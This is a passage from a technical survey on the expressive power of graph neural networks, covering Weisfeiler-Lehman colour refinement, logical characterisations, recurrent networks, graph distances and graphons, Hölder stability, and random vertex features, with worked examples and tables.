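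Two rounds of 1-WL already produce exponentially many colours. One construction takes a hub and joins it to 2s other vertices. Let s of these be neighbours of one another, and join each of the remaining s to between 0 and s − 1 vertices of that first group. Vertices in the first group have degree s or more, and the others have degrees from 1 to s. The colour of the hub after two rounds lists the degrees of its neighbours, so it shows which s degrees occur in the second group. There are

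$$\binom{2s-1}{s}$$

possibilities, which is the lower bound that Rosenbluth uses. For s = 50, graphs with 101 vertices give the hub about 5 × 10²⁸ different colours. A network whose pooled results have 10·log₂ n bits in total can keep about 10²⁰ vertices apart. Every vertex in these graphs is within two steps of every other, so the number of layers is not what limits the network.

This count does not apply to Bravo and colleagues' network, which separates everything that T rounds of 1-WL separate in graphs of any size, because the network uses exact real numbers and an activation function other than ReLU. Among architectures in practical use, the only possible exceptions Rosenbluth knows of are graph attention networks and graph transformers, since they weight messages with exponentials.

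### Properties that one network computes exactly

To describe what a fixed network can compute, logicians restrict the targets to yes-or-no properties of a vertex and ask for exact expression, meaning that one network returns the right answer at every vertex of every graph. For such properties, exact expression differs little from approximation. For example, if a network's output x is always within 1/4 of the correct value, 0 or 1, then clip(2x − 1/2) is exactly that value. So if a class of ReLU networks cannot express a property exactly, it cannot approximate it to within any error below 1/2 either.

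Graded modal logic builds properties of a vertex from its labels, using "not", "and", and statements of the form "at least c neighbours have the property φ". It is part of first-order logic, whose formulas can say that some vertex or every vertex satisfies a condition on labels and edges. In 2020 Pablo Barceló and others proved that message-passing networks without readout can express every property in graded modal logic and no other first-order property.

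One direction of the proof turns a formula into a network. Every part of the formula gets one number per vertex, which is 1 where that part is true and 0 elsewhere:

| Part of the formula | Computation |
|---|---|
| not φ | clip(1 − φ) |
| φ and ψ | clip(φ + ψ − 1) |
| at least c neighbours have φ | clip(sum of φ over the neighbours − c + 1) |

Take the property "blue, with at least two neighbours that have no red neighbour", and the path a–b–c–d–e, in which a is red and the other vertices are blue. The network needs one layer for each of the last four rows:

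| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a red neighbour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has no red neighbour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least two neighbours without a red neighbour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The whole property | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The weights depend only on the formula, so the same four layers work on every graph.

The other direction uses a theorem by Martin Otto. The output of a network with d layers depends only on the colour after d rounds, and a first-order formula can count only up to some limit. If such a network computes a property that a first-order formula can define, Otto's theorem implies that the property depends only on a coarser colouring, which counts neighbours of the same colour only up to some number c. With finitely many labels, this colouring has finitely many colours after d rounds, whatever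 the size of the graph, and a formula of graded modal logic can describe each of them.

The theorem covers only first-order properties, so it does not apply to "more red neighbours than blue ones". One sum layer computes that property by adding 1 for every red neighbour and −1 for every blue one, then clipping the total. The theorem does not apply to reachability either, which is also not first-order and which no network with a fixed number of layers computes.

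### Adding a readout

The natural logic for networks with a readout in every layer is C², first-order logic with only two variables and with quantifiers of the form "at least k vertices". Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved in 1992 that C² separates the same pairs of graphs as 1-WL. It can express properties that refer to vertices anywhere in the graph, such as "at least three red vertices are not neighbours of this vertex". Barceló and others showed that networks with a readout in every layer express every property in C², but left open whether they express any other first-order properties.

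They are not, as Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, prove. Their example is easiest to explain for graphs whose edges are arrows. The property is that the arrows form a linear order, so that any two vertices have exactly one arrow between them, from the smaller to the larger. Their network has three layers:

1. A vertex with r incoming arrows gets the number $10^r$. In an order of four vertices these numbers are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.
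2. Each vertex adds up the numbers of the vertices whose arrows point to it, which gives 0, 1, 11 and 111.
3. The readout checks that all the numbers from the first layer are different, and that a vertex with $10^r$ has a sum consisting of r ones.

If both checks succeed, the arrows form an order. Three vertices whose arrows run in a circle all get 10 in the first layer and fail the check.

No formula of C² expresses this property. Suppose a formula has nesting depth ℓ and counts up to c. Take an order with 2ℓc + 3 vertices (eleven if ℓ = c = 2) and reverse the arrow between the vertex just before the middle and the vertex just after it. These two and the middle vertex now form a cycle, so the result is not an order. With counts capped at c, each round of recolouring can single out at most c more vertices at each end of the order. After ℓ rounds the vertices around the middle still have equal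 colours, so the formula has the same truth value on both graphs. To extend the argument to undirected graphs, Hauke and Wałęga replace each arrow with a path of three edges and mark its direction by the colours of the two inner vertices.

The proof allows the layers to compute functions such as $10^r$, which a ReLU layer cannot compute, so it does not settle the question for the networks people train. The gap also disappears on graphs of any size whose degrees stay below a fixed bound, where the first-order properties that networks with readout can express are exactly those definable in graded modal logic extended with counts over the whole graph.

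Hauke and Wałęga (2026), in *How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, prove that if layers may apply any function, networks with d layers and no readout express exactly the properties that d rounds of colour refinement determine, on graphs of every size. With a readout, sum pooling is enough to express everything that d rounds of the strict 1-WL test determine. The readout supplies the number of vertices n, which lets the layers encode multisets of colours as sums of powers of n + 1.

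This freedom also reverses the advantage of mean pooling over sum pooling. When layers can divide, a sum network can compute the mean by dividing the total by the number of neighbours. In this setting, Hauke and Wałęga show that sum networks express strictly more yes-or-no properties than mean networks, and mean networks strictly more than maximum networks. Without readout, maximum networks express exactly the properties definable in plain modal logic, which can express "some neighbour has φ" but cannot count. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* finds the same order for each fixed graph size.

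Hauke and Wałęga leave open how sum and mean compare when layers consist of a linear map and a ReLU. They conjecture that a mean network can express a property that no sum network can, even with a readout. Each neighbour of a vertex v has some share of red neighbours, and v has the property if these shares average above one half. A mean network can compute this with two layers and a threshold.

### Arithmetic, and counting up to a limit

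Barceló's theorem does not cover properties such as "more red neighbours than blue ones". Later results close this gap either by extending the logic to express more of what networks compute or by restricting the networks.

Michael Benedikt and others extended the logic in 2024 with Presburger quantifiers, which state linear inequalities between numbers of neighbours, such as "twice the number of red neighbours is at least the number of blue neighbours plus 3". Luo and Virtema describe the result as a full correspondence between networks and logic, no longer limited to first-order properties. The correspondence is easy to see for networks that have rational weights and use the clip function throughout. All features start as 0 or 1, so every unit computes a fraction with a fixed denominator and clips it to between 0 and 1. Each layer therefore has finitely many possible values, and whether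 a unit takes a given value is a linear condition on how many neighbours have each of the earlier values. Conversely, one clipped unit can evaluate any such inequality with whole-number coefficients.

Martin Grohe's characterisation from the same period instead adds terms that count vertices, together with built-in relations, which are fixed tables of numbers that may differ for each graph size. It concerns exact expression, but by families of networks in which each network handles one graph size and the networks may grow polynomially with that size.

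Conditions that multiply counts, such as "the number of red vertices times the number of blue ones exceeds a bound", go beyond linear inequalities. *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks* (2026) shows that networks with mean pooling over both neighbours and the whole graph can express such polynomial conditions on input graphs that meet certain restrictions. Averages make some products possible because they stay between 0 and 1. Suppose 3 of 10 vertices are red and 4 are blue. A first readout gives every vertex the red share, 0.3. Each vertex then computes ReLU(0.3 + b − 1), where b is 1 for blue vertices and 0 for the rest, so blue vertices keep 0.3 and the others get 0. The next average is 4 · 0.3/10 = 0.12, the product of the two shares. With sum pooling, the first readout would be a count of unlimited size, and no fixed weight is large enough to replace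 every such count with 0 at the other vertices.

Bernardo Cuenca Grau and others took the second route in 2026 and restricted the networks. In their bounded networks, the pooling functions ignore multiplicities above a limit c. With c = 2, five red neighbours and one blue neighbour have the same effect as two red and one blue. On graphs without labels, such a network can give vertices at most 3 different vectors after one layer (for no neighbour, one, or at least two) and at most 3 · 3³ = 81 after two. A logical formula can describe each of these finitely many cases, so the correspondence with logic is exact without requiring the property to be first-order.

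Luo and Virtema extend this to networks that pool over copies of a chosen pattern, such as all triangles through a vertex, instead of single neighbours. Each set of patterns has its own version of colour refinement and its own graded modal logic, and networks with bounded counting express exactly the properties definable in that logic.

### Repeating the layers

The reachability example failed only because the number of layers was fixed, although the layer itself works for graphs of every size. A recurrent network repeats the same layers, with the same weights, for a number of rounds that depends on the input. If it applies the clipped sum n − 1 times, where n is the number of vertices, it computes reachability on every graph.

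Recurrence also overcomes the limits of pooling. In *Repetition Makes Perfect*, Rosenbluth and Grohe (2026) study recurrent networks with a single layer, sum pooling, ReLU functions and rational weights. The targets are computable functions that assign each vertex a bit string, with the same string for any two vertices that have the same colour in every round and lie in graphs of the same size. They prove that for each target, one of these networks computes it exactly on graphs of every size, and that the networks compute no other functions. This is the exact counterpart, for one network, of the fixed-size theorem about 1-WL.

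Their construction makes every vertex do the following:

1. The vertex collects its colour after 2n rounds. Written out as nested multisets, this colour could be exponentially long, so the vertex stores it as a graph of polynomial size in which equal parts appear only once.
2. From the colour it computes, in polynomial time, some graph with n vertices that contains a vertex of this colour. The result need not be the original graph. For a vertex of the six-cycle, it may be two triangles.
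3. It evaluates the target on the graph it has found. The target has the same value there, because it depends only on the colour and on n.

A layer of ReLU units can carry out these steps because a ReLU network that feeds its output back into itself can simulate any Turing machine, as Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1992. Adding messages does not preserve the machine's number format, so Rosenbluth and Grohe's network converts each message into a format that addition does preserve, then converts the sum back. Vertices also finish the simulation's steps at different times, so one part of the layer keeps them synchronised.

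The theorem requires each vertex to receive the number of vertices n and the length of the longest feature as part of its input. Rosenbluth and Grohe prove that n is indispensable, and reachability shows why. On a ring without red vertices, a network that does not have n must at some point stop and answer 0, say after 1,000 rounds. In a ring of 3,000 vertices with a single red one, the vertex opposite the red one is 1,500 steps away. For the first 1,000 rounds it receives the same messages as in the ring without red vertices, so it also stops and wrongly answers 0.

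*Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus* (2025), by Bollen and others, avoids this condition by stopping the network only when all vertices signal that they are finished, which amounts to a check on the whole graph. In the ring of 3,000 vertices, the run continues as long as values near the red vertex are still changing. Without n as input, such networks express every property of the graded μ-calculus, which is graded modal logic plus definitions by repetition. For example, the logic defines reachability as the smallest set that contains all red vertices and every vertex with a neighbour in the set. The guarantee is narrower than Rosenbluth and Grohe's because it covers only the properties of one logic, while theirs covers all computable functions that respect the colours.

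For outputs on whole graphs, Rosenbluth and Grohe average the final values of all vertices and apply one ReLU network to the result. Their theorem then holds for connected graphs, because every vertex can compute the answer for the whole graph and averaging equal answers leaves them unchanged. It fails in general, for example when the task is to decide whether *a* is odd in a graph with *a* separate edges and otherwise isolated vertices. Each vertex's final value can depend on the number of vertices, *n*, but not on the structure of the other components. For a fixed *n*, the average therefore changes linearly with *a*, while the correct answer alternates up to *n*/2 times. The final ReLU network has a fixed number of bends, so for large *n* its error must be at least 1/2 for some *a*.

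Adding a sum over all vertices to every round removes both conditions, because the network can then count the vertices and pass information between components. The functions it computes at a vertex are those determined by the strict 1-WL test, which also counts non-neighbours.

Rosenbluth and Grohe show that the additional time is at most proportional to $n^{10}k^2$, where k is the length of the features. For 100 vertices and one-bit features, this bound is $10^{20}$ rounds, ignoring constants, though nobody has shown that so many are necessary. The numbers inside the network must also be able to grow with the graph. Networks restricted to floating-point numbers of a fixed length are strictly weaker, even if they repeat their layers.

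### Exact expression and approximation

Even when a network and its numerical target use the same pooling, the network may be able to approximate the target but not compute it exactly. *On the Expressive Power of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Geerts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2022) compares sum networks with a small language of formulas, which combine features by adding, scaling, applying continuous functions and summing over neighbours, in any order. If ReLU is the only function a formula applies, a ReLU network can compute the same values exactly on all graphs. If the formula uses other functions, a ReLU network can still approximate it to within any ε, provided that degrees are bounded and the features come from a compact set.

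These conditions matter, for example, when the function to approximate is the square of the sum of the features of a vertex's neighbours. No ReLU network approximates x² on all whole numbers. But if the features lie between 0 and 1 and no vertex has more than p neighbours, the sum lies between 0 and p, and a ReLU network can approximate x² on that interval as closely as desired, however many vertices the graph has.

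Much of the fixed-size theorem still holds if the degree is bounded. The neighbourhood within d steps of a vertex then has bounded size, however large the graph, so these neighbourhoods form a compact set if the features do. One network with d layers can therefore approximate, on graphs of every size, any continuous function of a vertex's neighbourhood that d rounds of 1-WL determine. When degrees are unbounded, graph limits are another way to regain compactness, but they use a different notion of when two graphs are close.

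The table lists which kind of result each theorem gives. In every row except the first, one network serves all graph sizes.

| Result | Exact or approximate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Azizian and Lelarge: all continuous functions that 1-WL determines | approximate | network depends on n, compact features |
| Rosenbluth and colleagues: sum networks imitate mean and maximum | approximate | bounded features |
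| Rosenbluth and colleagues: the feature c at the centre of a star | exact for mean and maximum, not even approximate for sum | unbounded features |
| Barceló and others: graded modal logic | exact | no readout, converse only for first-order properties |
| Hauke and Wałęga: first-order properties beyond C² | exact | readout, layers that can compute powers |
| Benedikt and others: linear inequalities between counts | exact | yes-or-no properties |
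| Geerts and colleagues: formulas with functions other than ReLU | approximate | ReLU network, bounded degree, compact features |
| Rosenbluth and Grohe: all computable functions of the colour and n | exact | repeated layers, n in the input |

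## From equal or different to how far apart

Removing one edge from a ring of 1,000 vertices leaves a path. 1-WL separates the two graphs in one round, because only the path has vertices of degree 1. When a three-layer network with mean pooling runs on both graphs, with the degrees as initial features, only the four vertices nearest each end of the path can have vectors that do not occur in the ring. If the final values lie between 0 and 1 and the readout averages them, the two averages differ by at most 8/1,000.

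To return 1 for the ring and 0 for the path, the last step would have to magnify this difference by a factor of at least 125. With a million vertices, the factor is 125,000. The two graphs are separable at every size, but a network with modest weights gives them nearly equal outputs. The usual results on expressive power establish whether two graphs can be distinguished. Sverdlov (2026) points out in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* that these results do not control how far apart the representations are. To control that, we need a distance between the graphs themselves.

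### A distance that refines 1-WL

If 1-WL distinguishes two graphs with adjacency matrices A and B, they have no fractional isomorphism X with AX = XB. One can still ask how close AX and XB can come, and Jan Böker's tree distance measures this. For two graphs with n vertices each, it is

$$\delta(G,H) = \frac{1}{n^2}\ \min_X\ \max_{S,\,T}\ \Big|\sum_{v \in S,\ w \in T} (AX - XB)_{vw}\Big|,$$

where X has non-negative entries with rows and columns summing to 1, S runs over the sets of vertices of G, and T over those of H. The distance is zero exactly when 1-WL does not distinguish the graphs.

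Let G be the four-vertex path and H the four-cycle. If S and T contain all vertices, the entries of AX sum to 6, the degree sum of the path, and those of XB sum to 8, whatever X is. The maximum is therefore at least 2. Setting every entry of X to 1/4 makes it exactly 2, so the distance is 2/16. The same argument gives a distance of 2/n² between the path and the cycle with n vertices, or 0.000002 for n = 1,000.

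For the path and the star with three leaves, let T contain only the centre of the star. The corresponding column of XB sums to 3, the degree of the centre. The same column of AX sums to an average of the path's degrees, which is at most 2, so the difference is at least 1. Sending half of each middle vertex of the path to the centre and spreading the rest evenly over the leaves attains this bound, so the distance is 1/16. The path is nearer to the star than to the four-cycle, although adding one edge turns it into the cycle and no single edge change turns it into the star.

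Other distances use optimal transport to compare the colours themselves. Optimal transport turns one distribution into another with the smallest possible total of mass times distance moved. In *Weisfeiler-Lehman meets Gromov-Wasserstein*, Chen, Lim and colleagues (2022) built such a distance, which is computable in polynomial time and positive exactly when the test distinguishes the graphs. The distance averages over neighbours, and averaging cannot separate vertices that all start with the same colour, so they included the degrees and the number of vertices in the initial colours.

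Böker, Levie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, avoid this workaround by giving each neighbour the mass 1/n and counting any difference in total mass towards the distance. After one round, a vertex's colour is its degree divided by n. The colours are 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 in the four-vertex path, and all 1/2 in the four-cycle. Half of the path's vertices therefore differ from the cycle's by 1/4, so the distance after one round is 1/8.

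After two rounds, a colour is a distribution of first-round colours. An end of the path has mass 1/4 at the colour 1/2, and a vertex of the cycle has mass 1/2 there, so the distance between them is 1/4. A middle vertex of the path has mass 1/4 at the colour 1/4 and mass 1/4 at the colour 1/2, so its distance from a vertex of the cycle is 1/16. The average distance over the four vertices of the path is 5/32.

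| Pair | Edges to add or remove | Tree distance | Transport, one round | Transport, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-vertex path, four-cycle | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Four-vertex path, star | 2 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| Six-cycle, two triangles | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distances differ on which of the first two pairs is closer. However, the same sequences of graphs converge under all of them, and approximation depends only on which sequences converge.

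### Graphs of all sizes in one compact space

*A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (Amran, Gilat and Levie, 2026) explains that the conditions of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem are in tension. Compactness requires graphs to be close together, but a network is not continuous if the graphs it tells apart are too close.

If the distance between two graphs is the number of edges that must change to turn one into the other, non-isomorphic graphs are always at least 1 apart, so the set of all graphs is not compact. Under the cut distance, from the theory of graph limits, the set becomes compact once the limits are added. However, the cut distance between the six-cycle and the two triangles is positive, even though no message-passing network can separate them. The tree distance is never larger than the cut distance, and it is zero exactly when the networks cannot separate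 two graphs.

The limits are graphons, which are symmetric functions W(x, y) with values between 0 and 1. The points x and y in the interval from 0 to 1 represent vertices, and W(x, y) is the weight of the edge between them. A graph with n vertices becomes a graphon if each vertex gets an interval of length 1/n. A growing sequence of random graphs in which every edge has probability 1/2 converges to the graphon that is 1/2 everywhere.

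Jan Grebík and Israel Rocha showed that 1-WL also works on graphons. Since a vertex in a graphon can have infinitely many neighbours, its colour is a measure instead of a multiset. The first colour is the same for all vertices. The next is the total weight of the edges at the vertex, which corresponds to degree divided by the number of vertices in a finite graph. Each further colour records how much of that weight goes to vertices of each colour from the previous round. These nested colours are called iterated degree measures, and *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* describes them as the counterpart of computation trees. A whole graph corresponds to the distribution of these measures over all its vertices.

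The matching networks divide sums by the number of vertices in the whole graph:

$$h_v^{(t)} = \varphi_t\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u \text{ a neighbour of } v} h_u^{(t-1)}\Big), \qquad F(G) = \psi\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} h_v^{(L)}\Big).$$

This differs from the mean over neighbours, which divides by the degree. The functions $\varphi_t$ and ψ must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning the difference between two outputs is at most a constant times the difference between the inputs. On a graphon the sums become integrals.

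### A theorem that does not depend on size

Böker and colleagues prove that these networks, with L layers, can approximate every continuous function of the colour distribution after L rounds, uniformly over all graphons. Every finite graph is a graphon, so for each such function and each ε, a single network with fixed weights has error at most ε on graphs of every size. The space of graphons is compact, so this theorem doesn't need the bound on n that made the domain compact in the fixed-size theorem.

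The proof is by induction on the rounds. Suppose L-layer networks approximate every continuous function of the colours after L rounds. A colour in round L + 1 is a measure on those colours. If two such measures differ, some continuous function has different integrals under them, so some L-layer network does too. The next layer computes these integrals. Layers can also combine several integrals by sums and products, so the Stone–Weierstrass theorem applies to the colours of round L + 1. The argument does not need injective layers like those Xu and colleagues constructed.

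Homomorphism densities of trees are typical targets. For the path with two edges, the density is the share of all maps from its three vertices to the graph that are homomorphisms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_v \Big(\frac{\deg v}{n}\Big)^2.$$

The homomorphism density of the two-edge path is 10/64 in the four-vertex path and 12/64 in the four-vertex star. One layer computes deg v/n, which always lies between 0 and 1. A fixed ReLU network approximates the square on that interval, and the readout averages the results. The number of homomorphisms grows without limit, and a single ReLU network cannot approximate it for graphs of all sizes.

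Böker and colleagues also relate distances to outputs. If C depends only on the functions in the network, then

$$|F(G) - F(H)| \le C \cdot \delta_W(G,H),$$

where $\delta_W$ is their transport distance. Conversely, for every ε there are a depth, a bound on C and a number δ such that any two graphs whose outputs differ by at most δ, in every network within these limits, are at most ε apart. None of the three constants depends on the size of the graphs. The same holds for the tree distance and for the densities of all trees up to some size. But the converse comes from a compactness argument, which gives no formula for δ, so it does not say how small the difference in outputs can be for graphs at a given distance.

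### What continuity costs

Replacing every vertex of a triangle by two non-adjacent copies, and joining copies of different vertices, gives the octahedron, which has six vertices of degree 4. Each vertex is adjacent to two thirds of all vertices, as in the triangle, and the two graphs give the same graphon. All networks that divide by the number of vertices n therefore give them the same output. If the target is 1 for an odd number of vertices and 0 for an even number, any such network has an error of at least 1/2 on one of the two graphs. 1-WL distinguishes them by counting vertices, but the parity of that count has no continuous extension to graphons. The tree distance therefore refines 1-WL only among graphs of the same size.

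A target can also be discontinuous without depending on the number of vertices. An example is whether a graph has an isolated vertex, which 1-WL determines in one round. In a complete graph on 1,000 vertices, isolating one vertex removes 999 of the 499,500 edges and moves the graph a distance of at most about 0.002. As the graphs grow, this distance tends to zero while the target still jumps from 0 to 1, so any one network has a worst-case error of at least 1/2.

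The restriction is most severe for sparse graphs, such as molecules and road maps. A ring of 1,000 vertices is only 0.002 away from the 1,000-vertex graph with no edges. A continuous target must have almost the same value on all large graphs of bounded degree, so the theorem gives very little information about these graphs.

### Vertex features and sparse graphs

The theorem of Böker and colleagues covers graphs without features. *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* (Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie, 2024) extends it to graphs whose vertex features are vectors of bounded length. The first colour of a vertex is its feature, and each later colour keeps all the earlier ones. The distance between two colours is the sum of the distance between the features and the transport costs of every round. With this distance, the space is again compact,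 the networks are Lipschitz continuous, and they approximate every continuous function on graphs of all sizes. These properties also bound the error on new graphs.

Their proof has to deal with nested measures that no graph produces. For example, a nested measure can describe a vertex whose neighbours of one colour make up half of all vertices, even though only a quarter of all vertices have that colour. An approximation theorem on the space of all nested measures covers only target functions that extend continuously to these measures, so Rauchwerger and colleagues also prove the theorem directly for graphons with features.

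Computing the distance over $L$ rounds takes a number of steps proportional to $L N^5 \log N$ for graphs with up to $N$ vertices. For 1,000 vertices that is more than $10^{15}$ steps per round, so in practice network outputs, which take much less computation, serve as a substitute for the distance.

Böker and colleagues leave open how to treat mean and maximum pooling, because their proofs use sums over neighbours. Nerem and colleagues define metrics for these cases in their work on networks across graph sizes. They represent a neighbourhood as a probability measure for mean pooling and as a closed set of vectors for maximum or minimum pooling. Two sets are close in the Hausdorff metric if every member of each is near a member of the other. The neighbourhoods {a, b} and {a, a, b} are at distance zero for the maximum but not for the mean. These metrics require every vertex to have at least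 one neighbour.

Amran and colleagues remove the restriction to dense graphs. They represent a graph by the operator that pools the neighbours' values, and require only that the total weight at each vertex is bounded by a fixed r. Weights of 1/n give the dense theory, and weights of 1 give sum pooling on graphs with degree at most r. With weights of 1, every vertex of the ring has total weight 2, so the ring stays far from the graph without edges, however long the ring is. Amran and colleagues prove that the space of these operators and their limits is compact, and that networks can approximate every continuous function on it.

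High degrees remain a problem. The centre of a star with k leaves has total weight k under plain sums. Dividing each message by the square root of the product of the two degrees reduces this to √k, which still exceeds any fixed bound for large k. With an averaging readout, the network also cannot compute the parity of the number of vertices, because all vertices in rings of 1,000 and 1,001 vertices get the same colour.

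### Networks with random weights

According to the theorem, all networks together determine the distance between two graphs. This suggests that many random networks used together might retain most of the information even without training. Böker and colleagues tested this on six classification benchmarks. They kept the input and hidden layers at random values and trained only the layers that turn the result into a prediction. The networks had three layers and vectors of length 512, and both kinds divided sums by n. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten splits of the data.

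| Dataset | GIN, trained | GIN, random | GraphConv, trained | GraphConv, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 79.0 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 78.0 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 70.0 | 70.7 | 59.1 | 65.8 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 46.3 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| NCI1 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| PROTEINS | 73.5 | 73.5 | 71.5 | 71.8 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 89.7 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 77.2 |

GraphConv is the plain layer of Morris and colleagues, with two weight matrices. Random weights matched or beat trained ones in about half of the cases and cut training time by 20% to 46%. On the Reddit threads, training improved results by five to seven percentage points. Wider random networks did better, which fits the theory. Adding layers helped at first and then hurt. Because the splits were random, the experiment does not test whether a network trained on small graphs works on larger ones.

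In another experiment, Böker and colleagues generated a sequence of 50 random graphs, each with 30 vertices in two groups. The probability of an edge within a group was 0.5, and the probability of an edge between the groups rose from 0.1 to 0.5 over the sequence. They compared each graph with the last one and found that the distance between a random network's outputs on the two graphs followed the transport distance between the graphs more closely as the network became wider. Rauchwerger and colleagues found a similar correlation when the vertices had features.

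### How sharply networks separate

Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, measure how much of a small difference between two inputs survives in the output. A function f is lower-Hölder with exponent α if, for some constant c > 0,

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \ge c \cdot d(x,y)^{\alpha}$$

for all x and y. With α = 1, halving the distance at worst halves this guaranteed difference, and with α = 3 it divides it by eight. Since no single ReLU network separates all multisets, Davidson and Dym ask for the inequality only on average over random weights, using the root mean square of the difference.

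The multisets {−ε, ε} and {−2ε, 2ε} are 2ε apart. A layer that sums ReLU(x − b) over the members separates them only if b is between −2ε and 2ε. Above that range all terms are zero, and below it every ReLU passes its input on, so the sums agree because both multisets add up to zero. Within the range, the sums differ by at most ε. If b is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, it falls in this range with probability 2ε, and the root mean square of the difference is about 1.15·ε^{3/2}, or 0.00115 for ε = 0.01. Reducing ε to 0.0001 brings the inputs 100 times closer but the outputs 1,000 times closer.

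Davidson and Dym prove that 3/2 is the exact exponent for ReLU sums, as long as the range of b covers the features. Smooth activations do worse, although they can separate all multisets in theory. For example, {0, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 6} have the same sum and the same sum of squares. If we multiply all members by ε, the first- and second-order Taylor terms cancel, and the outputs differ only by a term of order ε³. For smooth activations on multisets with up to n members, the exponent is at least n.

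The exponents get worse with depth. They apply to the tree mover's distance, a transport distance between unfolding trees that Ching-Yao Chuang and Stefanie Jegelka introduced for finite graphs.

| Pooling | Multisets with up to n members | Network with K layers | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ReLU units | 3/2 | at least 1 + (K + 1)/2 | at least 3 |
| Sum of smooth units | at least n | at least $2^{K+1}$ | at least 16 |
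| Sorting | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lower bounds come from trees whose leaves carry multisets like {−ε, ε} and {−2ε, 2ε}. Davidson and Dym trained networks to classify pairs of such trees. Graph Isomorphism Networks, graph convolutional networks and attention networks all stayed at chance accuracy (50%), although 1-WL separates the trees. A network that sorts the neighbours' values and sums them with weights set by rank reached 100%, as did one that places the threshold b between the smallest and largest values it receives.

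Such trees are a worst case, and the gains from sorting on ordinary data are small. On a benchmark for predicting peptide functions, sorting scored 0.694 against 0.686 for a graph convolutional network, and on a second peptide task the convolutional network did slightly better. Sorting also requires knowing the largest neighbourhood size in advance, because the network pads every neighbourhood to that size.

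### Networks with bounded distortion

*FSW-GNN* (Sverdlov, Dym and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for padding. Its layer projects the neighbours' vectors onto a direction and sorts the resulting numbers. It treats the sorted list as a step function on the interval from 0 to 1, so that lists of any length are comparable, and computes one coefficient of the function's cosine transform. The pooled vector contains these coefficients for many directions and frequencies, along with the number of neighbours.

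For graphs with at most N vertices and features from a compact set, they prove that

$$c \cdot \rho(G,H) \le \|F(G) - F(H)\| \le C \cdot \rho(G,H)$$

with constants 0 < c ≤ C, for almost every choice of weights. Here ρ is an unnormalised relative of the tree distance that also compares features. The network needs N layers and vectors of length 2Nd + 2, where d is the length of the features. The ratio C/c limits how much the network can distort distances. Networks that pool by sum can separate the same graphs, but they never satisfy the left-hand inequality.

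The proof uses the fact that, up to bounded factors, both sides are piecewise linear in the features and are zero for the same pairs of graphs. On a compact domain, two such functions are within constant factors of each other. This fails for smooth functions. For example, x² and |x| are both zero only at 0, but x²/|x| tends to zero there.

The theorem gives no values for c and C, and they may depend on N. Without the division by n², the distance between the ring and the path at the start no longer shrinks as they grow, but c may shrink instead. Sverdlov and colleagues also cannot rule out that the distortion grows with the number of layers.

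In their experiments, the network had to carry a feature from one vertex to another r steps away. It did so with 100% accuracy on three kinds of graph for every r from 2 to 15, but its accuracy fell once r exceeded 20. The other message-passing networks failed at smaller distances. The network beat a graph convolutional network, an attention network and the sorting network on six of nine vertex-classification benchmarks. The best published results, mostly from models stronger than message passing, were higher on all nine.

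## Random features and vertex identifiers

The 1-WL bound assumes that vertices with the same colour start with the same vector. If every vertex instead starts with its own random number, message-passing networks can separate the six-cycle from the two triangles, but the output on a given graph changes from run to run.

### One random sign per vertex

Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2020), in *Random Features Strengthen Graph Neural Networks*, explain the effect with unfolding trees. At depth three, the tree of a triangle vertex has eight leaves, and two of them are copies of the root, one for each direction around the triangle. The tree of a six-cycle vertex has no copy of the root at that depth. If all vertices have different numbers, a vertex lies on a triangle exactly when its own number appears among the leaves of its depth-three tree.

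Even a random sign per vertex, +1 or −1, is enough. Nerem and colleagues use a network with three layers that computes

$$F(G,x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v \big|\,x_v + (M^3x)_v\,\big|,$$

where $x_v$ is the sign of v and M replaces every value by the mean of the neighbours' values. Number the six-cycle from 1 to 6 around the ring, and the triangles 1 to 3 and 4 to 6:

| Signs of vertices 1 to 6 | Two triangles | Six-cycle |
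|---|---|---|
| + + + + + + | 2 | 2 |
| + + + − − − | 2 | 1 |
| + − + − + − | 1 | 0 |
| Mean over all 64 draws | 5/4 | 1 |

The mean is 1 plus the probability that a three-step random walk ends where it began, because the products of signs from different vertices cancel on average. That probability is 2/8 on a triangle and 0 on a six-cycle. The difference of 1/4 does not shrink as the graphs grow by adding triangles to one and six-cycles to the other.

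### Invariance on average

A network with random vertex features can give different outputs when run twice on the same graph, so a single output is not a graph invariant. The probability distribution of the output is invariant, because all vertices draw their features independently from the same distribution and renaming them changes no probabilities. The mean output is therefore also invariant, and averaging several runs gives an estimate of it.

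For some tasks the variation between runs is useful. In a ring of 600 vertices, 200 are enough for a dominating set, but a deterministic network gives all vertices the same output, so it must select all or none. Higher-order networks have the same problem, because the ring's symmetries map any vertex to any other. Sato and colleagues prove that a network with random features can find, with high probability, a dominating set at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(Δ+1) + ε times as large as the smallest, where Δ is the largest degree. For the ring that is about 367 vertices. Averaging the runs would give every vertex the same value again.

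### Universality at a fixed size

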